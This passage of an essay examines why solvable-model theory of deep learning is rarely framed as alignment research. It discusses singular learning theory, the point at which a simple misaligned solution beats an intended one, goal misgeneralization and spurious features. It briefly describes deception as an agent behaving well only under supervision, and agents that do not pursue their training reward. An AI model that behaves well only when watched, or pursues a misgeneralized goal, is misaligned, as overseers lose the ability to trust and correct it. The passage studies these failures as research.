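The two communities also meet in different places. Simon and colleagues link the physics of deep learning to recurring events at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, the Aspen Center and the Les Houches school, and to research programmes such as the Simons Foundation's collaboration on the physics of learning. They associate mechanistic interpretability with the AI company Anthropic, the AI safety community and the effective altruism movement, but add that academic laboratories increasingly pursue it too. This separation could explain why one group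 seldom uses the other's terms, although the separation could equally result from their different interests.

Funding is a weaker explanation. Both Teacher-Mixture papers acknowledge Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, and the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, and Jain worked on the second as an intern at a computational neuroscience unit in London. But the Wellcome money was a core grant to a research centre, so it does little to explain why a particular project took the form it did. Ordinary science funding is also compatible with an explicit interest in alignment, since *You Are What You Eat* had a co-author supported by the European Research Council.

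Physicists' stated aims give a better clue. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues place their model in a long tradition of using simple, prototypical settings to interpret complicated behaviour. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a response to Simon and colleagues by a researcher in the area, picks out three open problems as especially interesting: what a theory of natural data would look like, how to predict the rate at which models improve as they get larger, and what makes a good optimiser. It gives scientific reasons for these choices, such as that solving the second problem would suggest that theorists had found the right concepts for understanding machine learning.

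The Teacher-Mixture papers do claim a social use, however, so curiosity does not explain the choice of fairness over alignment. Jain and colleagues hope their results will help people design corrections that take the stages of training into account, an application that concerns classifiers already in use.

Neither paper's main text takes a position on whether advanced AI is dangerous or explains why alignment is missing. The researchers may doubt the danger, but they may also be unfamiliar with alignment research or think a linear classifier is too simple to support conclusions about advanced AI. Not everyone who solves such models doubts the danger. Blake Bordelon, who worked with Canatar on the theory of kernel regression under shift, also co-wrote Simon and colleagues' paper, which gives safety as a reason to develop theory.

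### Doubts about theory among safety researchers

Doubts about theory among alignment researchers may also help explain why these models are seldom presented as alignment research. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections to theoretical work on alignment. One is that experiments are enough, since developers have reached today's capabilities with hardly any theory of how networks generalise. The other is that a deep understanding of networks is out of reach, so effort should go into deployment safeguards and policy.

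They answer the first objection with a comparison to steam engines, which engineers first improved by tinkering. As pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. Hoogland (2025) draws the same parallel in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. The comparison supports the claim that powerful technologies eventually need theory. It gives less reason to think the right theory will arrive in time, or that solvable models are the way to reach it.

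Their reply to the second objection is that interpretability researchers have already found meaningful structure inside large language models. They concede that it may still be impossible to understand the models well enough for safety.

Simon and colleagues face a related objection, that theorists understand only systems that are very primitive compared with a large language model. They reply that partial theories are already useful, and cite rules for dividing computing power between model and data, methods for transferring settings from small models to large ones, and better optimisers. These examples mostly make training cheaper or more predictable. The safety benefits they describe are ones a theory could bring in future. It could identify the variables that matter in a large model, which would help regulators describe what they are regulating, and it could put interpretability on firmer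 foundations. The titles of their ten open problems do not mention safety or distribution shift.

A safety researcher could accept every result in the paper by Simon and colleagues and still see little reason to work on the theory it proposes. Engineers can find some of the best-known practical results, such as how to adjust the learning rate for a wider network, by experiment or with rough calculations on toy models. The theory also describes coarse statistics of training, whereas someone auditing a particular network needs to know which computation that network has learned.

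This criticism applies only partly to the models in earlier sections. Researchers cannot use them to audit a network either, but several of them calculate how often a student fails on rare examples while its average error is low, and that failure rate matters for safety. Nobody can yet apply those calculations to a large model.

### A simple solution and an intended one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect theory to alignment more directly than Simon and colleagues do. Developers align current models mainly by shaping the training data, for example with selected demonstrations or human preferences. The data affect the course of training, training determines the network's internal structure, and that structure determines how the network behaves in new settings. Two networks can perform equally well in training but have different structures, so testing them on familiar inputs may not show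 which one is safe. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite solvable-model results by Saxe, Canatar and their colleagues as evidence that networks learn some patterns earlier and more reliably than others.

Their main formal argument comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many different parameter settings can compute the same function. It measures a solution's complexity by the learning coefficient λ (not the ridge penalty of earlier sections). As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A solution with a small λ therefore has more parameter settings near it that work almost as well.

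Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two small examples. A loss of w² is below ε only when w is within √ε of zero, so λ is ½. A loss of a²b² has two parameters, but λ is still ½ because the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero. An ordinary bowl-shaped loss with two parameters would have λ = 1.

Now suppose that a complex, intended solution competes with a simple, misaligned one. Let Δℓ be the amount by which the simple solution's average loss exceeds the intended one's, and Δλ the amount by which the intended solution's learning coefficient exceeds the simple one's. After n examples, the Bayesian log-odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

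Δλ · log n − Δℓ · n.

The simple solution is more probable until n/log n reaches Δλ/Δℓ, after which the intended solution becomes more probable. A learner with too few examples can therefore prefer the wrong solution even if the intended one is uniquely optimal for the data.

The formula applies to shortcuts. If a shortcut is right 95% of the time and the student's confidence matches that accuracy, the shortcut's loss is about 0.20 per example higher than a perfect rule's. With Δλ = 100, the shortcut is more probable than the perfect rule up to about 4,200 examples. If it is right 99% of the time, it remains more probable up to about 17,400.

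This is nearly the same trade-off as in Marty and colleagues' compression account of simplicity bias, where a predictor's total penalty was L + N·D. The main difference is that the penalty for complexity grows with log n here, whereas the description length L was fixed. Marty and colleagues present the trade-off as a theory of when networks use spurious features, while the other group presents it as a reason why alignment is difficult. Whether such work is called alignment research evidently depends on more than the mathematics.

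The argument has an important gap, because the formula describes Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. As the formula would suggest, training first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. However, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised the training problems. Simplicity can thus favour either the intended behaviour or the shortcut. Levine calls it a central and still open question whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds.

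Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also name goal misgeneralization as a challenge. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions help determine its data, so a theory that takes the data as given is incomplete.

### An invitation to mathematicians

Levine goes further and asks mathematicians to choose problems partly for their bearing on AI safety. The survey is organised by mathematical field so readers can start from what they already know. Its open problems require no experience in AI safety.

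One of Levine's questions closely resembles those researchers answer with solvable models. Researchers have trained networks to multiply elements of a finite group, a set with a multiplication rule, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. The networks do this using some of the group's irreducible representations, the basic ways of expressing its elements as matrices. Networks with different random starting points use different representations. Levine asks for the probability of each outcome as a function of the network's width and the strength of its weight penalty.

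Group multiplication is harmless, but Levine presents learning it as a safety problem because of "selection", in which training picks one of several algorithms that fit the data equally well and the training loss is not enough to tell which. Levine also cites the experiments of Langosco and colleagues as evidence that an agent need not adopt its training reward as its goal, and calls for a theory that could predict an agent's effective goal from how developers trained it.

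### Safety failures as failures to generalise

More broadly, many safety failures can be seen as failures to generalise. Developers would presumably not release a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it does harm later, a likely reason is that its circumstances have changed. Even deception can fit this description, since an agent that behaves well only under supervision has not generalised its good behaviour to unsupervised situations. This view is useful because researchers can test for such failures through behaviour, without first settling what the agent's true goal is.

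The argument has exceptions. Developers can miss a rare fault in training or release a system despite a known one, and several agents can cause harm together even if each is safe alone. The Teacher-Mixture results on fairness are also an exception, because the groups' accuracies already differ on the training distribution. Models in which a spurious correlation stops holding fit the argument much better, but even a definition this broad would not cover all of the solvable-model literature.

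### What would a shared label change?

Shared terms would mainly help researchers find each other's results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues left inductive biases out of their theorems. Solvable models make it possible to calculate these biases for simple students, but a researcher who searches only for "goal misgeneralization" might never find the calculations. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts co-wrote the paper with those theorems and *You Are What You Eat*, so he has worked in both areas, but few such connections will form by chance.

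Levine thinks mathematics marginalised itself when mathematicians treated cryptography, numerical analysis and computational complexity as other people's subjects, which is a reason to worry about how research is labelled. Work on these models can be both mathematics and alignment research, since someone can prove a theorem for its own sake and also ask what it implies for safety.

The case against relabelling is that "goal" suggests more than a linear classifier has. Levine discusses a thermostat that keeps a room warm when connected to a heater. If it is connected to an air conditioner instead, it makes a cold room colder, because it still reacts in the same fixed way. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would need some model of how its actions affect the world. Like the thermostat, a classifier that relies on the background of a photograph keeps applying its rule when the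 correlation between background and label reverses.

It can also be unclear whether an error comes from a model's goals or its beliefs. Levine describes a delivery drone with a harmless goal that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map is faulty. A classifier that names a digit by its colour could be "trying" to report the colour, or "trying" to report the digit while "believing" that colour reveals it. Its answers are the same in both cases, so calling the error a wrong goal would go beyond the evidence. When the core feature is noisy, the second description is arguably better, because colour really was informative in training.

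Calling this work alignment research could do practical harm in the study of fairness. If a classifier is inaccurate for women because a trial recruited too few of them, the trial's designers can correct the problem by recruiting more. Describing the result as a machine with the wrong goal would draw attention away from their decision. The label could also make a result about a linear student sound like evidence about how capable agents behave, which none of these models provides.

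These objections concern the word "goal" and don't justify keeping the two literatures apart. Theorists could describe a paper on spurious features as a calculation of which rule training selects when several fit the data almost equally well. They could then cite the experiments on goal misgeneralization as cases where the same question arises for agents. Levine's term "selection" works here because it applies to a linear classifier as accurately as to an agent that runs past a coin. To say that a student has a goal, theorists would then need separate evidence, such as skilled behaviour directed at the same wrong outcome in many new settings.
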